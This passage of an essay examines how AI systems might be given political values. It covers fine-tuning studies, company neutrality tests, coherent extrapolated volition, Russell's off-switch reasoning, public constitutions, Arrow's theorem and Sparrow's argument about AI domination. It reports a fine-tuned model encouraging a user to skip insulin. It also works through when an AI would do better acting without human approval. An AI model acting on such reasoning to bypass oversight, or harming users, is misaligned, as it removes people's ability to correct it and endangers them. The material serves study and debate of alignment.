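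The effect spread well beyond the training subject. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly to the right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Training on just 100 right-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved Llama-2 to the right on the economy and race, though hardly at all on immigration. The model still shifted when Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 slanted answers in with 52,000 ordinary ones.

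These figures are less impressive because the prompt that Chen and colleagues give for collecting the models' answers asks for a response that reflects "a distinct political ideology". A model that honestly summarized both sides would not have followed the prompt. The scores may therefore partly reflect which ideology a model picked when told to pick one. However, the trained models also moved in the expected directions on the Political Compass Test.

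Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used much blander material. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on dry, academic answers to 200 economics questions. One set of answers favoured free markets and fiscal restraint, another leaned left, and a third was balanced. They also made sets resembling data a business might use, such as advice on pricing or on handling complaints at work. They then used a language model to rate how far each trained model had moved on subjects outside its training, such as criminal justice and the environment.

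| Training examples | Number | Average shift on other political subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.19 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.17 to the left |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | 0.14 to the right |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | 0.13 to the left |
| Workplace advice that stressed structural causes | 50 | 0.15 to the left |

Answers to questions about holidays and food also shifted, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. Models trained on right-leaning answers became more likely to turn right at a fork and to stir clockwise. Free-market economics doesn't explain a preference for stirring clockwise, so the training seems to have strengthened whatever the network associates with the word "right", including the direction.

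The pattern held when Graham and colleagues replaced the judge with multiple-choice questions, but the size of the shift varied widely. Training on the economics answers shifted Gemma-3, a smaller open model, by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples roughly halved the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 and removed most of the rightward one. The training did not make the models noticeably worse at arithmetic, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the change.

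Some of the trained models also became more extreme. When Graham and colleagues asked open questions about what the models thought of various groups of people, the original GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer. The model trained on right-leaning economics did so 28 per cent of the time, although its training examples contained no such answers. Its extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, and also from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts designed to draw out hard-left views. The training had apparently weakened the model's general restraint as well as moving it to the right.

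A developer could easily miss these changes. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's instructions instead of fine-tuning it. The model then answered economics questions much as the fine-tuned model did, but it moved far less on other subjects. A developer who liked the results of such a trial could then fine-tune the model and get opinions on other subjects that the trial had not shown. Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right.

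*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an explanation for this kind of spread. Some units in the network, called general political neurons, affect its stance on many political subjects, while others affect only one. Fine-tuning on one subject adjusts both kinds. When the researchers held the general ones fixed during training, the unwanted effects on other subjects fell by only 20 per cent, so either the explanation is at best incomplete or the method misses some of the neurons involved.

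The direction of the spread isn't always predictable either. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of the model Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. He expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. He asked both to rate their support for various causes from 0 to 9.

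Both copies' answers changed in much the same way. Each became more supportive of both the right to bear arms and abortion. The original model had rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, but both copies sometimes gave it 1. When Terry asked the southern copy to explain such a rating, it sometimes defended the number and sometimes said that it should have been a 9. He suggests that the training may have taught the models to state opinions, which the original usually denied having, or that it may have made them less coherent. A change in a model's political answers therefore does not prove that the model has acquired an ideology.

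Where the spread has a clear direction, it looks more like Converse's account of belief, in which people adopt a package of opinions from others, than like reasoning from principles. This is a problem for a designer whose ideology doesn't match the American package. A libertarian might train a model on free-market economics and hope that it would also oppose long sentences for drug offences, since both positions limit the state. But the training would probably push it towards the American right's views on crime. She could add examples about drug sentences, then immigration and policing, to correct this, but each addition might shift the model's views on something else. She would also have to think of every subject on which the package differed from her views, which is close to the work she had hoped to avoid by using an ideology.

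### From opinions to conduct

If people's politics affect how they spend money or do their jobs, a model's politics might affect its work too. Zhou and Ackerman tested one version of this idea, using each model's own ranking of outcomes in four areas: policies, and lives saved by country, by religion and by animal species. They gave the model a writing task, such as an essay or the summary of a grant proposal, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was judged the best. For one piece, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and for the other, it came from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two pieces without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

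If the model had been trying harder for the outcomes it ranked highly, the judges should have preferred that version. In 8,400 comparisons they chose it 51.2 per cent of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. No combination of model and task showed a clear effect.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version | Combinations with a clear effect |
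|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urged to make a strong effort, or not | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Called "world-class" or only "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The last two rows show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell the difference. The models also wrote worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, so the sponsor's promise did affect their writing. Whatever the ranking measures, it did not give the models an incentive to write better.

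This is good evidence against treating the rankings as hidden motives, but it leaves a large gap, because Zhou and Ackerman looked only at the quality of the work, in tasks where the outcome was a prize and not the subject. Preferences could still affect advice. A civil servant may write equally good reports for governments she voted for and against, and still give them different advice on how to spend the budget. Zhou and Ackerman mention another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, which came closer to decisions about money. In that study, models' donation advice and patterns of refusal matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research in which models endorsed a position and then acted inconsistently with it.

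Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. They asked models open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option at the top of their own ranking more than 60 per cent of the time. This goes further than choosing between A and B, though the models still only stated a choice and did not have to act on it.

They also tried to give a model new preferences. They used a language model to simulate an assembly of citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to make the same choices as the assembly. On choices held back for testing, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But when they asked it open questions, the retrained model named its own top-ranked option only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent before. In this case, training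 changed the model's multiple-choice answers without making its free answers follow its own ranking more often. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and larger ones might do better.

Training on one subject can also give a model an outlook that affects its advice on others, even if the developer didn't intend this. Besides their political experiments, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 pseudoscientific answers about food safety. When a user then said he was skipping his insulin because he believed blocked chakras cause diabetes, the model encouraged him, though skipping insulin can be fatal. Its score for how firmly it challenged dangerous delusions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.74 to 0.10.

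There is much less direct evidence about models that spend money, control equipment or use software tools than about the opinions models state. A useful test for the valley would be to give a trained model several hundred invented droughts and let it set the valves. The testers would change the wording, the names and the order of the options, and compare its decisions with those of the untrained model. They would include some cases that socialists have never discussed, and ask a panel of socialists to decide all the cases. If the model agreed with the panel on the familiar droughts but not on the new ones, it would have learned to imitate the outlook but not to extend it. If the panelists disagreed with one another, as libertarians do about the patented pump, no score could show that the model had applied socialism correctly.

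Until developers have results like these, the evidence should worry people about as much as it reassures them. A left lean on a questionnaire is weak evidence that a model will work less hard for conservatives, and training a model to sound like a socialist gives equally weak evidence that it will share the water as a socialist would.

### Tests of neutrality

Most companies don't want their general-purpose models to have a political outlook. OpenAI wrote in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and described a test for such bias. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. It counts five kinds of behaviour as bias. The model may present a political opinion as its own, cover only one side where several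 deserve attention, or use language that inflames the user's feelings. MediaPost reports that bias usually took these three forms, and that the other two, dismissing the user's view and refusing to discuss politics, were rare.

According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's summary of the results, OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 showed 30 per cent less bias than the company's earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. Most people aren't asking about politics, however, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 1 per cent of the political ones. The estimate also depends on OpenAI's own idea of bias, and *OpenAI wants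 to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (Edwards, 2025) objected that the company had not properly defined its terms.

Anthropic published its own test of political bias in November 2025. It compares a model's answers to paired prompts, a method the US budget office later suggested to federal agencies. The aim, as quoted in Fortune (2025), is to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". The test uses 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*, and also records how often a model refuses to answer and how often it acknowledges opposing arguments.

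*Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports that Anthropic's two Claude models scored 94 and 95 per cent for even-handedness, while GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as Claude. The test covers single exchanges about US politics, so it doesn't show how a model responds when a user argues with it at length.

Claude also graded the answers, including its own, which is an obvious weakness. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral in tone but had not done what the user asked. The graders agreed about what Llama 4 had written but applied different standards of equal treatment. Axios' *Anthropic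 tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic admitted people have not agreed on what counts as political bias or how to measure it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a model writes equally good essays for and against rent control but recommends rent control when asked for its opinion. It would do well on Anthropic's paired requests for essays, but OpenAI's test would count the recommendation as a personal opinion. Another model might never state an opinion but write much better essays for one side, which Anthropic's test would detect.

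In an independent study, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors instead had users read models' answers on contentious subjects, and both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant (Harrison, 2025). Many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted to, and more users trusted those answers. Harrison was writing in May 2025, before either company had published its test, so Hall's results don't contradict the companies' scores for newer models. His results measure whether people on both sides feel they got a fair answer, which the companies' graders can't measure. But an accurate answer can also look slanted, so perceived slant is not always bias.

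These evaluations offer some encouragement to a designer who hopes to avoid choosing an ideology, because companies can measure some kinds of unequal treatment, and GPT-5's improvement suggests that they can reduce them. But each company first had to decide what neutrality required, and none of these tests requires the model to make a decision. A model with a high score will probably help the farmers and the townspeople equally well with their letters to the council, but the score doesn't measure how the model would divide the water between them.

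## Letting people's judgment supply the content

A designer who distrusts every ideology, including her own, could instead give the AI a way to find out what people want. In the valley, she would tell it how to learn what the townspeople, farmers and villagers want and how to combine their answers, rather than telling it to share the water by price or by need. She would still have to decide whose answers count, and whether to use what people say today or what they would say after more thought. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the most ambitious proposal of this kind.

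### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

Yudkowsky used Fred and his two boxes to separate a decision from a volition. Fred decides on box A, but his volition is for box B, which holds the diamond he wants. To extrapolate a volition is to work out what someone would want under better conditions. The AI would model each person's mind and predict how four changes would affect that person's wishes:

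1. **Knowing more.** Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
2. **Thinking faster.** Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
3. **Being more the person one wishes to be.** Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, the murder is not part of his volition.
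4. **Growing up together.** People change one another's minds, so the AI would have to predict their conversations as well as their private thoughts.

In the valley, a resident who wants the farms to fail because of an old feud may be like Fred planning the murder.

Such predictions can go wrong, and Yudkowsky named three quantities for the AI to track. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a resident would complain about water rationing and complain just as loudly if the taps ran dry. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, because he would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond was. A conclusion he would accept only after years of education and argument is at a medium distance, and one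 he would find incomprehensible is at a long distance.

The AI would then look for wishes that many people share, giving more weight to strong and settled ones. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He gave no formula, but for illustration, suppose 60 residents would slightly like green lawns, with a strength of 1 each, and 10 farmers desperately want to save their orchards, with a strength of 8 each. Adding up the strengths gives the farmers 80 and the residents 60.

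The AI would need less agreement to stop something than to make it happen. Yudkowsky imagined that our distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Similarly, a faint prediction that later generations will need the valley's groundwater might be enough for the AI to stop the town from draining it. If the predictions became too chaotic, a young AI would leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

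Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this within two days, because people might never manage to replace the programmers' first rules if every change needed broad agreement. He demoted the rules about weighing and vetoing to features that people might want in the world CEV produced. The starting procedure only had to find out what humanity wanted next, which might be a constitution, a different procedure or no such AI at all. Neither he nor anyone else has explained how to build any of it.

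### Yudkowsky's reasons

CEV leaves room for moral growth. Yudkowsky was troubled by how recently black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and he expected later generations to find some ordinary practice of ours just as shocking, perhaps caging chimpanzees or sending children to school. A machine that follows present opinion would preserve such practices, as would one that follows a short list of commandments its programmers got wrong. With CEV, the people whose wishes it extrapolates could discover the mistake.

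CEV also gives the programmers no special vote. Yudkowsky called them "ordinary shmucks" who had no right to count for more than anyone else. They would still choose the procedure, but they could not write their own views on property or religion into the AI.

His other political reason was that CEV gives people less cause to fight over the AI's goals. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are clever and cautious enough to fear making a mistake. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew writing a superintelligence. He would refuse if they told him to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice he would accept that could also lead him out of errors he doesn't know he is making. They might tell him to distrust his present opinions, work out what he would think if he knew more, and include everyone in the calculation. They then notice that he would give them the same advice.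 Both sides can accept the procedure if they expect further thought to prove them right.

This argument works only on people who think they might be wrong. A group that is certain of its creed, or that simply wants to rule, still gains by seizing control of the AI. Yudkowsky restricted his argument to projects run by people morally cautious enough to doubt themselves, and he admitted that he did not know whether even they would still have something to fight about.

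### Whether people would agree, and who decides

Yudkowsky had some reasons to expect extrapolated wishes to converge. Many disagreements come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which the AI would correct. He also thought goodwill adds up while hatred cancels out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, wanted compatible things.

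The first reason would end the traffic dispute between the Dexters and the Sinisters, but it would do less to settle the libertarians' disagreement about patents. Writers on both sides have thought about the question for years, and neither side is mistaken about how pumps work. More thought might make each side surer of its position. Goodwill doesn't settle the question either, because someone can love both the engineer and the farmer without knowing whether the farmer should be allowed to copy the pump.

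Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the AI should fail safely instead of forcing an answer. He would have let the programmers try a few versions of the procedure, but he distrusted anyone who went through sixteen of them looking for a good result. This is an honest way to handle failure, but CEV may then give no answer to exactly the questions that divide ideologies.

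The result also depends on who is in the group at the start. Yudkowsky would have begun with everyone alive and let them decide whether to admit others, such as chimpanzees. He recognised that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the 20 per cent who cared about fairness. If the AI in the valley starts with only the townspeople, they will decide whether the villagers have any say over their own drinking water.

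One of Yudkowsky's correspondents, a libertarian, worried that CEV could coerce some individuals. Yudkowsky refused to write in rights to prevent this, because an AI can learn of an inalienable right only from the people who believe in it. He expected humanity to add a bill of rights later, but thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also rejected starting with a procedure that extrapolated each person's volition separately. He argued that humanity could switch from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back, because no individual's wishes could change the rules for everyone. Extrapolating a six-month-old alone could also produce something very clever that was still an infant, because a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to grow into an adult. These are good reasons for caution, but a libertarian can fairly answer that a majority with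 power over him may never vote to give up that power.

The AI's starting procedure can even determine which procedure becomes permanent. Suppose the same 60 residents and 10 farmers have to choose a permanent voting rule. The residents mildly prefer one vote each, which suits a large group, and the farmers strongly prefer weighting votes by strength of feeling. If the AI starts with one vote each, that rule wins by 60 to 10. If it starts by weighting votes, weighting wins by 80 to 60. Each procedure leads to its own adoption, so neither can show which one the AI should have started with.

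Yudkowsky acknowledged the general problem, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He thought different starting points might lead to different stable results, and he was content with that as long as the result was a nice place to live. But someone has to judge what counts as nice, and the procedure was supposed to supply that judgment.

As a safeguard against catastrophe, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. But the judge might also veto the moral growth that CEV was meant to allow. For example, an American from 1800 who was shown the year 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage and vetoed that future.

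### Serving one person

Other proposals require much less prediction. In 2018 Paul Christiano used "alignment" in its narrower sense, for an AI that tries to do what its operator wants. Researchers call this intent alignment. The term describes the AI's aim, not its competence, so an aligned AI can still misunderstand an instruction. In the valley, such an AI would try to find out what the council meant, ask when it was unsure and accept correction.

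Intent alignment leaves the political choice to whoever gives the orders, so an AI aligned with the council would help it punish a district that voted against it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a less obvious danger, in which two rival campaign managers each ask their AI for help winning votes. Neither means any harm, but the competition pushes the AIs towards ever more persuasive messages until voters can no longer tell what to believe.

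Stuart Russell's proposal, set out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Its only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them mainly from what people do. Suppose the valley's AI has a plan that it thinks has a 0.6 chance of being worth 40 to people and a 0.4 chance of costing them 30. Acting at once is worth

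0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (−30) = 12

on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it shows people the plan and lets them switch it off, and they recognise a bad plan when they see one, the average is 0.6 × 40 = 24. The AI therefore does better by leaving the switch in their hands.

This depends on people's judgment being reasonably good. If they approve bad plans and reject good ones with probability *e*, the value of asking falls to 24 − 36*e*, and the AI does better by acting alone once they are wrong more than a third of the time. The incentive to ask also disappears if the AI becomes certain that its plan is good, even if it is mistaken.

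Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that methods like Russell's still require moral choices, because the designer must decide whose behaviour the machine learns from, including whether to leave out sociopaths. What people do is also poor evidence of what they ought to do, since everyone in the data may be wrong. When people want different things, Russell leans towards weighting their preferences equally, which brings back the utilitarian's problem of finding a common unit for different people's welfare.

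### Principles that people can share

Gabriel asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles for AI while people keep their different beliefs. He doesn't think designers should look for the true moral theory and build it in. Even if someone found it, he argues, that person couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone. John Rawls called this lasting disagreement among thoughtful people about how to live "reasonable pluralism". Because of it, a powerful AI that followed one moral doctrine would impose that doctrine on people who had good reasons to reject it.

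One of Gabriel's answers uses another of Rawls's ideas, the overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are his main example. One person supports them because she thinks God made life sacred, another because he sees them as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because they tend to reduce suffering. Gabriel reports that writers have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

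Human rights would forbid the valley's AI to poison a well or let the village go without drinking water. Gabriel points out that rights not to suffer harm have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to receive things, such as food or health care, give more guidance but have less support. Once everyone has enough to drink, neither kind of right determines how the AI should divide the remaining water between orchards and trout.

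Agreement on a word can also hide disagreement about its meaning. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found that they converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but interpreted them very differently. One person may think fairness requires only that the AI apply the same procedure to everyone, while another may think the AI must also consider who gains and who loses. Most of the guidelines came from richer countries, and companies wrote more of them than any other group did. Gabriel concludes that it might be premature to speak of a consensus.

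### Rules written by the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for large discussions. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region but excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training could not carry out, leaving 275 statements.

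To choose among these, the researchers used software to group participants who voted alike, which produced two groups. Each statement's score was the estimated probability that a member of one group would agree with it, multiplied by the corresponding probability for the other group. A statement supported by 95 per cent of a large group and 40 per cent of a small one would score 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, even though most participants may agree with it. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups would score 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would pass.

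*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' scores protects minorities better than an ordinary majority vote does, because a group of any size can block a statement by rejecting it strongly. But this protects only groups that the software identifies. Twenty people with an unusual religion might be grouped with hundreds of others and have almost no effect on that group's score.

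The public's rules overlapped by about half with the constitution Anthropic was using for its Claude models, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. One of the rules was "Choose the response that is most friendly", which uses the word the designer needed to define.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of them drawn from the public's views. The public's model did about as well as the other on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and showed less social bias in all nine categories measured. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The two models did not differ measurably in which American political groups their opinions most resembled. The public's model gave answers slightly less like those of every group, probably because it declined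 more often to give an opinion.

The experiment showed that ordinary people can supply usable rules. It is weaker evidence that the model obeyed them, since the researchers did not measure obedience directly. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a particular principle in its constitution. The researchers also left the model to settle conflicts between the rules. Because a statement needed support from both groups, the method tended to filter out the disputes that make people turn to an ideology. "Share the water fairly" would probably pass in the valley, while "share it by price" and "share it by need" might both fail.

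Klingefjord and colleagues thought the public's rules were too vague, and tried to collect something more specific. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and let them choose from three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about how to respond. When someone offered a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had focused on. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to. One participant began by calling abortion murder. After talking about a time when she thought she was pregnant, she arrived at a card about helping the girl follow her religious beliefs.

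GPT-4 next wrote stories in which an imaginary person moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. If most of them thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrows together formed a "moral graph". The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages. If one participant thinks value A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, both judgments count in favour of D.

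The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their own value ended up in a fair position. As the researchers added more judgments, one card, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the ranking on abortion. Interviews with women who had had an abortion or considered one produced this card more often than any other. The method gave weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand.

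These results are encouraging about how a chatbot should talk to a frightened girl, but the graph doesn't show that people would agree about abortion law. People who disagree about the law may still agree that an adviser should listen to her. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases may have affected the judgments. They had not yet tested a model trained on the graph, and they expected the method to fail where one side can gain only if the other loses, which is how many people in the valley would describe the drought.

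Organisers still influence the results of newer efforts. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to contested questions, and had revised parts of its Model Spec where their views differed from it, but the company decided which revisions to make. The simulated assembly that Mazeika and colleagues used in 2025 relied on a language model to predict what citizens would say.

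### Three voters and three programmes

Even with perfect information about what everyone wants, combining the answers can fail. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rank three programmes for the valley.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Markets | Allotment by need | Equal cuts |
| Ben | Allotment by need | Equal cuts | Markets |
| Carla | Equal cuts | Markets | Allotment by need |

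Ana and Carla prefer markets to allotment by need, Ana and Ben prefer allotment by need to equal cuts, and Ben and Carla prefer equal cuts to markets. Each programme loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent. If the AI holds two votes in succession and drops the loser of the first, whoever sets the order can choose the winner. For example, markets win if the first vote is between allotment by need and equal cuts, because allotment by need wins that vote and then loses to markets. Votes between two rules at a time, like those in the Democratic AI experiment, can run into the same problem.

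In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer way of combining rankings avoids every such difficulty. His theorem applies when at least two people, and a finite number of them, rank at least three options. A voting rule takes their rankings and produces a single collective ranking, without cycles. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works whatever rankings people have.
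- **Unanimity.** If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- **No dictator.** There is no one whose preference between any two options always prevails, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority votes between pairs fail because they can produce the circle above. A points system avoids the circle but breaks independence. Suppose a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. Three people rank markets first, allotment by need second and equal cuts third. Two others rank allotment by need first, equal cuts second and markets third. Allotment by need wins with 7 points to 6 for markets. If those two people now move equal cuts to the bottom, markets wins by 8 to 7. The result has reversed even though nobody has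 changed how they rank markets against allotment by need.

The theorem doesn't make every collective decision arbitrary. If the valley is choosing only how deeply to cut everyone's supply, and each person prefers cuts closer to their own favourite, majority voting doesn't go in circles, and the favourite of the person in the middle wins. Whole political programmes are less likely to fit along a single scale like this.

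A designer can also collect more than rankings. CEV would use the strength of people's wishes, which Arrow's theorem does not cover, but this requires a way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that information about how values fit together will help, though they have not shown that it overcomes the theorem. Their graph contained one small cycle, and they ignored its arrows. For harder cases they suggest voting or giving people separate models, but a vote may produce the circular ranking again, and separate models would not settle how the valley uses its one reservoir.

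### Whether the procedure is an ideology too

An opponent could say that all these methods replace one ideology with another. Counting everyone equally is a democratic principle that a monarchist would reject. Treating each person's considered wishes as the source of authority is a liberal principle, and Gabriel's approach explicitly starts from the idea that people are free and equal. Someone who believes that scripture should rule would reject that principle. These assumptions can also show up in the results. The highest-ranked value in the religious part of the moral graph gave weight to the girl's own conscience, but a believer who thinks she should simply obey her church might not see that as wisdom.

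Yudkowsky's answer to religious believers was that if a holy book really is the source of all goodness, people who knew more and thought better would come to see that, and CEV would follow the book. But this assumes that people reach religious truth by learning and thinking. Someone who believes it comes through grace or obedience has no reason to expect a machine's model of their reasoning to lead to it.

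A better reply is that the procedures decide less than a political programme does. People who start with equal votes can choose markets, public ownership or a king, and may be able to reverse that choice later. An AI built to maintain a monarchy gives the democrats living under it no such choice. Equal treatment is also easier to defend to strangers than a rule that favours one's own side, as the cautious programmers in Yudkowsky's story found.

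The objection is still correct about the foundations of these procedures, which combine values, beliefs about how people learn, and a favoured way of making decisions. That is enough to count as an ideology, and designers should defend it as one instead of claiming to be neutral. Gabriel accepts that it may be necessary to limit some practices despite widespread local support, for instance where a society approves of oppressing some of its members. That position is defensible, but nobody can derive it just by asking that society what it wants.

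### A kind master

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would not be free even if everyone accepted the procedure and the AI carried it out faithfully. He relies on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take account of your interests as you see them, even if they never do so. The slave of a kind master may never be whipped, but he lives as he likes only as long as his master allows it.

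Sparrow applies this to a superintelligent AI that could take control whenever it wished. A friendly one would treat us well, as a good owner treats a dog, but we would still be pets. He expects people would try to please it, just in case, and would struggle to make plans without worrying about its reaction.

He considers the reply that a friendly AI would consult us and do only what we decided. He thinks this isn't enough, because a free people must also be able to stop a government that ignores them, by overthrowing it if necessary, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. It also isn't enough for the AI never to want to harm us, because it would still have the power to do so. Freedom would require an AI that was unable to act against our interests, and he doubts that engineers could guarantee this. If they made its motives permanent, any mistake about what our interests are would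 become permanent too. He concludes that a concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

One reply is that Sparrow's standard is too demanding. Your neighbours could enslave you if enough of them joined together, and no constitution can make that impossible. If the mere possibility counted as domination, nobody would have been free. But neighbours would first have to organise, and some might refuse or warn you. A single AI stronger than everyone combined faces no such obstacle, so the comparison is a weaker defence of such an AI than it seems.

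Yudkowsky wanted humanity to stay in charge of its own future. He thought CEV would gradually turn into direct voting as people became wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. Sparrow could answer that the AI decides when people are wise enough, and that people cannot overrule it if it decides they never are.

A defender of friendly AI can accept that this is domination and still think it worthwhile. A person dying of a curable disease might choose a kind master with a cure over freedom without one. And if somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway, a friendly one is much better than an unfriendly one. These are serious replies, but both concede that something valuable is lost, and the second works only if nobody can prevent a superintelligence from being built.

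Sparrow's objection applies whether the AI follows libertarian rules, socialist rules or the extrapolated wishes of all humanity, but it applies much less if people can still switch the AI off. The valley's AI doesn't dominate anyone as long as the council can close the valves by hand and the people it serves, including the villagers downstream, can hold the council to account.
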